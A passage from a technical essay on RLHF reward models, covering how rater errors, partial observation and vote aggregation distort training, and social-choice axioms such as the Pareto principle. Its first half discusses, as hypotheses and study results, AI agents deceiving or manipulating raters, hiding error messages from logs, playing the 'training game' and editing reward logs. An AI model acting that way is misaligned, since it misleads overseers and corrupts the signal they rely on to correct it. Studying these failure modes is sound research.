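Getting from an unfaithful target to the death of the raters requires further assumptions. A chatbot that gives confident wrong answers can do real harm, but nothing in the running example leads to extinction. The items just before this one in MIRI's list supply some of the missing assumptions. A reward signal generated by humans does not reliably measure whether an action was good, because an AI can also obtain high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the humans. A system powerful enough to do this would do it if it optimised the signal strongly enough.

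Whether a KL penalty can hold back a rare and terrible response depends on how far the reward model overrates it. Suppose that one in a million responses from the starting policy manipulates the rater, and that β, the strength of the penalty, is 1. If manipulation scores 10 points more than anything else, training raises its frequency to about 2%. If it scores 20 points more, training raises its frequency to 99.8%.

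Stronger optimisation can still improve quality when raters err. Suppose that a response's score is its quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of any increase in score is then quality and half is error, so a response that scores 4 points above the mean is 2 points better than the mean. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires errors with a longer tail than this, so that the very highest scores come mostly from responses that humans badly misjudge. That is plausible for an AI that can manipulate people or tamper with its reward, but predictable rater errors alone do not imply it.

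### The objection from noisy labels

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the optimist Simplicia raises an empirical objection while arguing with the pessimist Doomimir. Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause "a small performance reduction, rather than ... death".

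In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more images with random labels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy even with 100 random labels for each clean one. Some random labels are correct by chance, so the right digit gets about 11 of every 101 labels, while each wrong digit gets about 10. With enough data, that small lead is sufficient for the network to learn the right digit.

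Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they gradually increased the frequency of the most common wrong digit until it tied with the right one. Performance stayed close to its level under uniform noise until just before the tie. They didn't test noise beyond the tie, and their noise depended only on which digit an image showed.

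Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a matching theorem in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. Suppose there are K possible labels, and with probability ε a label changes to one of the others at random. The right label keeps probability 1 − ε and each wrong one gets ε/(K − 1), so the right label remains the most likely as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K. Below that threshold, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible classifier without any special treatment of the noise. The threshold is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for a vote between two responses, where every wrong vote goes to the same response. The networks in these results can tolerate "massive" noise in large part because the mistakes are spread over many classes.

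The main problem with the objection is that it counts wrong labels across the whole dataset, while a network can learn a different answer for each kind of case it can recognise. Suppose a fifth of handwritten sevens have a crossbar, and raters label those sevens "four" 60% of the time. Only 1.2% of the labels in the dataset are wrong, compared with 89% in the most extreme MNIST experiment. But a network that can detect crossbars will classify every crossed seven as a four, and more labels from the same raters will only reinforce the error.

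Simplicia could fairly reply that overall accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points, the small drop she predicted. That is a good answer for a classifier, because someone else chooses the images it sees. But a policy produces the responses that the reward model scores, and training moves it towards the ones that score highly. If a policy could draw its own digits and was rewarded for anything that passed as a four, it might draw many crossed sevens.

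Accuracy can also hide a bias that doesn't change which answer is likelier to win. In the earlier example, a tilt of 1.0 cut the correct answer's lead from 1.5 to 0.5. A classifier that picks the likelier winner would still be right every time, but the policy would be trained on the smaller lead.

A tilt reverses the winner more often when the responses are closer in quality. If quality differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2, then among pairs where only one response is confident, a tilt of 1.0 makes the worse response win 19% of the time, compared with 8% if the standard deviation is 5. The label-noise results are therefore reassuring when the right answer is obviously better, but least so on the close or hard-to-check questions where developers most need good judgement.

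### Predicting the rater instead of the truth

A model could reproduce human mistakes by learning a few corrections, such as extra credit for confidence, or by learning to work out what a person would believe in any situation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the second possibility, which is more worrying because such a model would also reproduce mistakes that no rater has made yet.

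"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault in which an AI protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans train the reporter on easy cases, where they can tell from the video what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in hard cases, such as when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

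Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the forecast video would conclude and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. In the case of the faked picture, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

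If every training label is correct, a translator, which honestly reports what the model knows, and a simulator, which predicts what people would answer, match the labels equally well. Predictable human mistakes make the simulator match them better. If people predictably mislabel 10 of 1,000 training questions, the translator contradicts 10 labels and the simulator contradicts none. Agreement with the labels is the only measure available in training, so training favours the simulator over the honest translator.

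Even so, training need not produce a complete human simulator. A translator with a patch for those 10 questions would fit the labels just as well. If the 10 mistakes have one simple cause, the patch could be short, and the patched translator would still report the faked picture correctly. If people make many kinds of mistakes, the translator needs many patches, and a general model of human judgement becomes a simpler way to fit the labels. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside. They worry that even with perfect labels, which both a translator and a simulator would fit, the simulator might be simpler to learn. They remark that Yudkowsky seems more concerned with the quality of the data.

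Rewarding the reporter for some other desirable property may not help. One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator should ignore most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible. Its answers then vary a great deal but still don't tell anyone where the diamond is. This trick is much simpler and faster than translating whenever simulating a human is.

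These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible way a training method could fail, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would find. Simplicia is more hopeful, and mentions a video-game agent that learned to run to the right-hand edge of each level because its trainers always put the coin there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to teach the agent to go for the coin. But the fix worked because the trainers knew where the coin was. To separate the truth from what people believe, developers would need cases where people are wrong but the label is right.

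Ajeya Cotra made a related argument in 2022 about a policy that gets reward, rather than a reporter that predicts labels. She imagines a company, Magma, training a very capable model called Alex on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. Alex learns a good deal about its evaluators. Whenever they mistakenly prefer a bad result to a good one, a policy that gives them what they prefer gets more reward than an honest policy, and when they judge correctly the two get the same. So training favours what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means doing whatever gets the most reward, including being honest when that works best. Once such a model could take control of its reward, or if it had been behaving well to serve other aims, its record in training would not predict what it did next.

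If the evaluators catch a deception and penalise it, Alex learns to avoid that deception and others that are likely to be caught. Training puts no similar pressure on deceptions that nobody notices. Cotra's *Appendices without specific countermeasures* (2022) adds that the reward is ultimately a number that Magma's servers compute and record. Alex might be able to edit the logs before the evaluators see them, a security hole unrelated to how well people judge.

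The argument is stronger on which direction training pushes a model than on how far, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model actually tries. An honest model that never tries to fool its evaluators is never rewarded for doing so. Flattery is common enough in human writing for a language model to produce it by chance, but editing server logs takes a plan. In the dialogue, Doomimir expects powerful systems to make such plans because their power comes from general-purpose search. Simplicia answers that this depends on empirical facts about deep learning, "rather than something you could be so confident in from a priori philosophy". She is right that the argument doesn't establish how likely such planning is, but it does explain why good behaviour under evaluation would be weak evidence about a model that plans this way.

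### Why behaviour cannot settle what raters want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone does not allow a learner, however clever, to identify raters' mistakes and work out what they really wanted. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

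Several explanations then fit any behaviour perfectly. The person may be fully rational and doing exactly what they want, perfectly irrational and always doing what is worst for them when they want the opposite, or acting on reflex and wanting nothing. The earlier result about shared tilt in votes is a milder version of this problem, because it assumes that raters vote for higher quality apart from the tilt.

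The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, but that fails too. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that produces something. The true wants and biases together generate the behaviour, so

K(behaviour) ≤ K(true explanation) + c

where c is a constant. But a short recipe turns any behaviour into one of the silly explanations. For example, it can say "this person is fully rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly this". Hence

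K(silly explanation) ≤ K(behaviour) + c′

Together, these mean that the silly explanation is at most c + c′ longer than the true one, however complicated the person is. It may well be much shorter, because the true explanation also separates what the person wants from what they get wrong, which isn't needed to generate the behaviour.

People routinely infer what others want. When a chess player blunders, a spectator concludes that the player missed something, not that they wanted to lose. The spectator assumes that chess players usually want to win, which is an assumption about people in general that the moves alone don't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a learner needs some assumption like this, but it doesn't show that good ones are hard to find.

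The Bradley-Terry formula used in reward modelling treats raters as rational apart from random noise, so any tendency they share, including a shared error, counts as a preference. In that sense, the reward model is trained to match the wishes of imaginary people who would cast the same votes but make no systematic errors.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

A model's background knowledge might separate the truth from the raters' errors even if the labels can't. Simplicia points out that far more of the functions that fit a training set fail on new data than succeed, yet networks often find one that succeeds. Something in how networks learn favours sensible solutions, and pretraining on a huge amount of text should help. A model that already has a good representation of what makes an answer correct may use it to fit the votes and treat the exceptions as noise.

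Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had a small model label data, trained a much stronger pretrained model on those labels and scored it against the correct answers. The small model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong one for a future AI that is more capable than they are. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

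(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confident answers when they contradicted the labels raised this to nearly 80%.

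Students do not have to inherit all their supervisors' errors. This is evidence against the view that training must produce a faithful copy of the rater, but it is weaker evidence that the errors disappear. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the student agrees with 95% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. The student is then right 78.5% of the time. If the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed about 43% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling while repeating most of the supervisor's mistakes. The student would have made some of those mistakes anyway, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Finding out how many come from the labels requires comparing the student, question by question, with the same model trained on correct labels.

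Two of the findings are less encouraging for reward models. Students recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict human preferences between chatbot answers, which is the task closest to ordinary reward modelling. They also overfitted more to the supervisor's errors when those errors were easy to predict. A small model's mistakes are often hard for a stronger model to predict, but human mistakes may be easier. People have written about flattery, overconfidence and common misconceptions for centuries, and language models are trained on a good deal of that writing. Burns and colleagues list this difference as one reason their experiment may be too optimistic.

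Later work dropped the human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a pretrained model to search for labels that were mutually predictable and logically consistent, then trained the model on them. On three tasks (checking mathematical solutions, judging truthfulness and comparing chatbot answers), this matched training on the benchmarks' reference labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. That fits the idea that the pretrained model could already make these distinctions and that the crowdworkers' errors made training on their labels less effective. But the method can find only distinctions that are already salient in the model. It failed when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. For comparisons between chatbot answers, the reference labels are themselves judgements, so matching them does not rule out an error that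 the model and the judges share.

Yudkowsky's second step therefore does not follow automatically. The best explanation of the ratings includes the raters' errors, but training stops well short of that explanation, and on some tasks the resulting model is more accurate than one that fully explained the ratings. This advantage may disappear with more votes and longer training, which bring the model closer to the ratings, errors included. To know when to stop, a developer needs some correct answers to check the model against.

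### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can make the same error without being biased. A rater who reads an agent's report of its work may judge the report sensibly and still be wrong about the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of what an agent did and the developer trains as if they had seen everything.

Raters might compare two versions of an agent that installs software, seeing only the logs. One version succeeds 80% of the time and leaves any error messages in the log. The other succeeds 70% of the time and hides them. Raters who don't suspect this see a clean log from the second version every time and conclude that it always succeeds. They prefer it, so a reward model fitted to their votes gives it a higher average score.

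Underestimating work can also do damage. Suppose a quiet agent delivers work worth 0.9, but raters see so little of it that they estimate 0.6. A second agent spends part of its time writing progress reports, delivers work worth 0.8 and gets full credit for it. Raters prefer the second agent, although writing the reports reduces the value of its work by more than the reports are worth to the user.

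Lang and colleagues prove that one or both of these must happen whenever such training goes wrong. Let J be the true average value of a policy's work and J_obs the average value that raters believe it has. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the work, counting zero when they don't, and let E⁻ be the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training finds the policy with the highest J_obs, but its true value J is lower than the best policy's. Its J_obs is at least as high as the best policy's, so its J_obs − J must be larger. That difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so the trained policy must have a higher E⁺ than the best policy, a lower E⁻, or both. "When Your AIs Deceive You" calls the higher E⁺ "deceptive inflation" and the lower E⁻ "overjustification".

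"Deceptive" here describes the effect on raters, not an intention. The agent that hides errors doesn't need to model what raters believe, because its training rewarded clean logs. The result is therefore relevant to much less capable systems than Cotra's Alex. However, it assumes that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. A policy that stays close to its starting point may show little of either behavior.

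Knowing exactly what raters saw and what they inferred from it would help, but it may not be enough. Suppose two outcomes look identical and raters think each is equally likely. They would vote the same way whether the first is worth 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The developer would need a further assumption about how rewards work to determine which outcome to aim for.

### An experiment on misleading raters

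The best-known attempt to observe this in language models is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained models to answer questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and to write programs for problems from the APPS dataset. Human evaluators had a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the story questions and 18.3% on the programs. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard practice, and later papers have often cited it as a natural example of misalignment.

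Researchers who had planned to build on the experiment later found serious problems in its code. On the story questions, the program cut each story to a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which usually wasn't enough text to determine the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, without any of the story. When the researchers repeated the training, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Since neither model had the evidence, the policy could raise its reward only by making its argument sound better, which could include inventing quotations.

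The researchers then corrected one experiment, the version of the story task that used a general-purpose reward model. They gave both the reward model and the policy the full story, which required a policy that could read longer texts, and had the policy reason step by step before answering. This time, reward and accuracy rose together.

They also ran the new set-up while again giving the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, so the missing text mattered a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference, but the researchers did not test the two separately.

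Wen and colleagues replied that many training frameworks shorten texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long sources either. The second point has some force, since a reward model without access to the story is an extreme case of the partial observation that Lang and colleagues describe, and their analysis would lead one to expect persuasive false arguments. But the paper didn't mention the missing stories, and withholding them from the policy as well removed its chance to earn reward by being right. The original result applies to training in which the policy and reward model can rarely check the truth, and provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces the same effect.

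The correction covers only one of the experiments, and it compares the reward model's scores with the correct answers without repeating the human evaluation. The researchers found milder problems in the programming task, such as a length limit that cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the training. They would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect on that task, and they still think it's clear that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

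## Whether reward models respect unanimous preferences

A reward model can rank responses badly even when its raters make no mistakes. Fitting one score to many people's votes settles their disagreements, much as an election does, and the method used affects which response scores highest. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such methods, tests them against axioms, conditions a reasonable method should meet.

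One of the least demanding axioms is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers A to B, the group should rank A above B. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply it to reward models. Suppose each rater has a complete ranking of the responses and always votes by it. Write w(A over B) for the share of raters who rank A above B. A method of fitting rewards satisfies the principle if, whatever the rankings are,

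w(A over B) = 1 implies r(A) > r(B)

Every standard voting method passes this test in ordinary elections.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies the condition to the policy rather than the rewards. If every rater prefers A to B, the policy must give A at least as often as B. A policy trained with a KL penalty can fail this condition even when the rewards are right. For example, if the starting policy gives B ten times as often as A, and A's reward is 1.0 higher, then with a penalty weight of β = 1 the trained policy still gives B 3.7 times as often. A higher reward for A guarantees only that training moves the odds towards A, so the condition on rewards is the better test of how the raters' votes were combined.

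### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under three conditions, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited votes, samples every pair of responses equally often and lets the reward model give each response any score.

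The proof is short. At the lowest loss, the slope in each response's score is zero, which requires

Σ σ(r(A) − r(c)) = Σ P(A over c)

where both sums run over the other responses c. The right-hand side is A's Borda count times the number of other responses. The left-hand side is larger for a response with a higher score, so the scores and the Borda counts must put the responses in the same order.

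Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. (These letters no longer stand for the hedged and confident answers of the running example.)

| Response | Share of votes against each rival | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% | −0.99 |

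A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B gets the highest reward. If a policy starts out equally likely to choose each option, training it on these rewards at β = 0.25 makes it choose B 89% of the time.

B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank A last. The result's dependence on C is harder to defend. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.20 higher than B. Adding C, which every rater thinks is worse than B, puts B ahead by 0.53. So the developer's choice of whether to include a third response can decide which of the other two wins.

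This unrestricted fit satisfies the Pareto principle. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to that response. A therefore does at least as well as B against every third response and wins every vote against B, so A has a higher Borda count.

The argument depends on the even sampling. Suppose three equal groups rank four responses, from best to worst, as A B D C, D C A B and C A B D. Everyone prefers A to B. But if the dataset contains only comparisons of A with C, C with D and D with B, then C beats A, D beats C and B beats D, each with two thirds of the votes. The reward model fits all three results exactly by scoring B 2.08 higher than A.

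### Differences among raters that the reward model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects votes but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

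Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to 80% of users by 1 point each and raises it for the other 20% by 10 points each. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of users vote against the mention. This happens without anyone voting by mistake, because votes don't measure how much each person gains or loses.

Borda count has the same limitation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' rankings of all the responses. A response that would change a student's life therefore counts for little more than one the student likes slightly better than the rest. This isn't always a defect, because, as they add, favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses correctly by average benefit. Bradley-Terry does so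 when the hidden differences act as well-behaved random noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses, but the grant does not divide users at random.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness votes in their experiment. For half of the pairs, raters had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The reward model's input did not include the criterion the rater had used. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot.

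| Votes used for training | Harmful answer scored higher, on jailbreaks | Agreement with raters, on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

For a quarter of the jailbreaks, the model trained on both sets of votes scored the harmful answer higher. The raters may have followed their instructions perfectly, since a harmful answer can be the more "helpful" one, in which case one set of votes raises its score and the other lowers it. In another version, the reward model predicted a spread of possible scores for each response, and the researchers ranked responses by the low end of that spread. This lowered the figure to 13.4% but also reduced helpfulness somewhat, to 66.2%.

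### Rewards that depend on fixed features

A reward model has to score responses using features they share, because a separate, unrelated score for each response would be useless for scoring new ones. Relying on shared features can lead the model to violate the Pareto principle.

Ge and colleagues describe each response by a list of numbers, x, and define its reward as a weighted sum, r = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, with the same weights θ for every response. Each rater also ranks responses by a weighted sum, but with their own weights. Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment falls within this setting whenever people's utilities are linear in this way.

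The theorem covers every convex loss that never decreases as the rewards move further against a vote, except trivial losses that are lowest when all rewards are equal. It therefore covers the Bradley-Terry loss. For each covered loss, there are raters and responses for which the best-fitting θ gives B a higher reward than A even though every rater prefers A.

The cause is easier to see in a smaller example, where responses differ only in detail and plain language. Two thirds of raters value a unit of each equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about plain language. In half of the comparisons, one response has an extra unit of detail only. In the other half, one response has an extra unit of both. Two thirds of raters vote for the more detailed response in both cases. The log-odds of a two-thirds vote are 0.69, so the best fit has θ₁ = 0.69 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.69, where θ₁ is the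 weight on detail and θ₂ is the weight on plain language. Therefore θ₂ = 0.

This fit gives plain language zero weight because adding it did not change anyone's vote. It did strengthen the majority's preference, but votes don't record the strength of a preference. Suppose one new response has one unit less detail and two units more plain language than another. The majority prefer it because they value the added plain language more than the lost detail, and the minority prefer it because it has less detail, yet the reward model scores it 0.69 lower.

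That reversal would disappear if a little over 1% of the votes came from pairs like the last one. Ge and colleagues wanted a failure that survives even when raters have compared every pair, including the unanimous one, so they needed a cleverer construction:

1. Put three responses at a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority of raters rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a. With a two-thirds majority, the best Bradley-Terry fit is θ = (0.47, 0), so again the second feature gets no weight.
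2. Add a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b have slightly less of the first feature, by an amount ε. The copy of c, called c′, has ε less of the first feature and δε more of the second, and everyone prefers it to c.
3. Make ε very small. Comparisons that involve the copies now almost repeat the original ones, and the comparison of c′ with c has almost no effect on the fit because the two are so close together. So θ stays near (0.47, 0), and c′ scores lower than c.

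The published proof mistakenly takes δ below 1, which would make raters who weight both features equally prefer c to c′. The theorem still holds, because Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that correcting one value repairs the proof, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses δ = 2.

The violation in this construction is tiny. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 2, c scores only about 0.004 higher than c′, so even at β = 0.25 training raises the odds of c against c′ by less than 2%. The main harm is that the policy doesn't learn a preference that everyone shares.

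Ge and colleagues also propose a method that satisfies the principle, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills a ranking from the top, giving each place to the response that beats the most others by majority vote, as long as some linear reward could put it there without reversing a unanimous preference. They need the condition on unanimous preferences because, as they prove, every linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair will sometimes violate the Pareto principle. When *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulated the construction, leximax Copeland kept the unanimous preference in all thirty runs at every sample size. But its top-ranked response was no better for the worst-off group than the top response under Bradley-Terry.

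### Richer rewards and better-spread comparisons

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that reward models can violate unanimous preferences even when the reward is moderately more complex than a weighted sum of features. This can happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two up, with suitable limits on the size of its weights.

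The construction for polynomials arranges the responses so that the best unrestricted rewards lie on a flat plane, and uses enough responses that no other polynomial of the allowed degree gives the same rewards. The extra flexibility therefore doesn't help, and adding a near-copy of one response produces the violation, as before. This takes 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The number grows faster for networks, and the construction uses 1,683 responses for a network of width 10.

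For every model size, some dataset makes the model violate the Pareto principle. But for any given dataset, at least with polynomials, a high enough degree can give every response its own score, and the model then satisfies the principle if sampling is even. Hollender and Kraiczy's result therefore doesn't show that a large model will fail on the data its developers have.

They also explain the failure by a limit on the size of θ. With a single rater, there is no disagreement, but the overall size of θ can still be fixed. If two of the three responses are nearly identical and the third is far away, getting the large differences right then lowers the loss much more than getting the small one right. The best fit therefore uses all of θ's limited size for the large differences and can reverse the small one. When several raters disagree, no explicit limit is needed, because large weights raise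 the loss on any comparison where some raters voted the other way.

If frequent or large differences dominate the fit, spreading the comparisons more evenly should help, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it does for linear rewards. Each comparison can be represented as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, and at least two raters have different weights, the best fit satisfies the Pareto principle, even on pairs that nobody compared. If the fitted weights θ reversed a direction that every rater prefers, turning θ towards that direction without changing its length would bring it closer to every rater's own weights. This would lower the loss for all of them, so θ could not have been the best fit.

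In the example with detail and plain language, the arrows had only two directions, 45 degrees apart, and collecting more varied pairs would have prevented the violation. Equal lengths matter too, since Hollender and Kraiczy found a violation when the directions were evenly spread but the lengths were unequal. A developer can rescale the lengths in the loss, but may have to collect new votes to fill in missing directions.

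Even with this ideal dataset, the rewards may contradict the majority on some pairs when another reward function would match it on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that rewards should always follow the majority when they can. With two groups of raters, a rule that did so would have to switch abruptly from one group's weights to the other's as their shares crossed 50%, and a compromise may be better.

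Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals on real rankings from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. They sampled 500 questions, used an existing language model to turn each statement into 768 features, and fitted a linear reward. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which penalises a linear reward directly for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong, reversed 0.44% and 1.72%, respectively.

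An unrestricted fit would have reversed none of the unanimous preferences, because each group ranked all four statements. The 2.24% that were reversed must therefore result from the linear reward or from imperfect fitting. The figure for majority preferences is harder to interpret, since Borda count itself reverses some of them. Both figures come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they are weak evidence of how often reversals would occur on new statements.

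Unanimity among five raters can also be luck. The untilted raters in the running example each choose the better of two responses 62% of the time. Five of them all agree about 10% of the time, and occasionally they all pick the worse response. Among hundreds of raters, full agreement is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto principle matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better on all three should surely score higher.

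### Votes that no single score can fit

Reward models cannot fit some patterns of disagreement, however rich their features. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A B C, B C A and C A B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit this cycle, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score. The raters are not unanimous about any pair, so this fit does not violate the Pareto principle.

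Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how such cycles interact with a reward model's features. They start with the loss of a model that predicts every vote share perfectly, and split any loss above that into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from responses that the features don't distinguish, while the agreement cost comes from vote shares that no single score can match even when the features do distinguish the responses. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing cycles that coarser features hid.

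The three-way cycle shows both extremes. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the pooled votes look evenly split and any loss is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the same amount of loss is agreement cost instead. The predictions are 50% in both cases.

Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated votes and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that richer representations can make a reward model worse. But a model with more features can always reproduce the scores of a model with fewer, so adding features could never make a perfectly fitted reward worse. The rise in total loss must come from the way they fitted or constrained the rewards. This rise may still matter in practice, since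 nobody fits reward models perfectly, but better fitting would address it without discarding features.

### Distortion without error

Combining votes can therefore add a systematic distortion separate from rater error. When raters share a bias towards confident answers, their votes are wrong, and a reward model that fits them well reproduces the error. In this section's examples, by contrast, every rater votes for exactly what they prefer, and the distortion comes from the pairs the developer sampled, the features the reward model uses, or the attempt to fit everyone with one score.

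A developer can find a reversed unanimous preference by comparing the rewards with the votes, then change the loss, add features or collect more varied comparisons, all without knowing which response is really better. This comparison does not reveal a bias that the raters share, and a method that respects unanimity more strictly would reproduce that bias more faithfully. If every rater prefers a confident falsehood, the Pareto principle requires the falsehood to get the higher reward.

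### From linear rewards to large neural networks

The theorems of Ge and colleagues apply most directly to a reward model whose language model is frozen, where training adjusts only the last layer, a weighted sum of fixed features. Developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features too. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to networks of any fixed depth and to transformers, but they have not proved this.

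Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the features line up in some special way. With 768 features, that covers 769 responses. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least 130,000, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a dataset of realistic size. This doesn't imply violations of unanimity, however, and the known violations in richer models depend on carefully placed responses.

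The near-copy is the part of the construction most likely to apply in practice. For example, two long medical answers might be identical except that one corrects a wrong dose in the other. Every rater who noticed the change would prefer the corrected version, but the two texts have almost the same features, and thousands of votes about length, tone and layout influence the weights more. The budget argument suggests that a reward model may give the two answers nearly the same score, or may score the wrong one higher.

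None of these papers tested a fully trained language-model reward model on the unanimous preferences of a large group. Such a test would be fairly cheap. A researcher could make one unmistakable correction to each of several hundred answers, confirm that a few dozen raters all prefer the corrected versions, and count how often the reward model scores the corrected version lower than the original.

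## Whether unanimous preference is a reason when everyone is mistaken

The Pareto principle requires a rule to follow unanimous preferences even when everyone is mistaken. Whether this is a flaw depends on why unanimity is supposed to matter.

Suppose a community is deciding whether to give all its members a new treatment. Each person gains 10 points of well-being if the treatment works and loses 5 to side effects if it doesn't. Everyone wants the treatment because they believe it works with probability 0.9, which makes the expected gain 8.5 points. But the true probability is 0.2, so each person would lose 2 points on average. The treatment would be worth having only if the probability were above one third.

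The name "Pareto principle" covers two claims. The welfare version holds that the group should rank A above B if everyone is better off with A. It counts against the treatment, whereas the preference version, which researchers apply to reward models, supports it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls the welfare version the principle of "compatible welfare" and suspects that the preference version gets much of its appeal from it. He illustrates the difference with a smoker who prefers to keep smoking although quitting would be better for him overall, even counting the frustrated craving.

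### From preference to welfare

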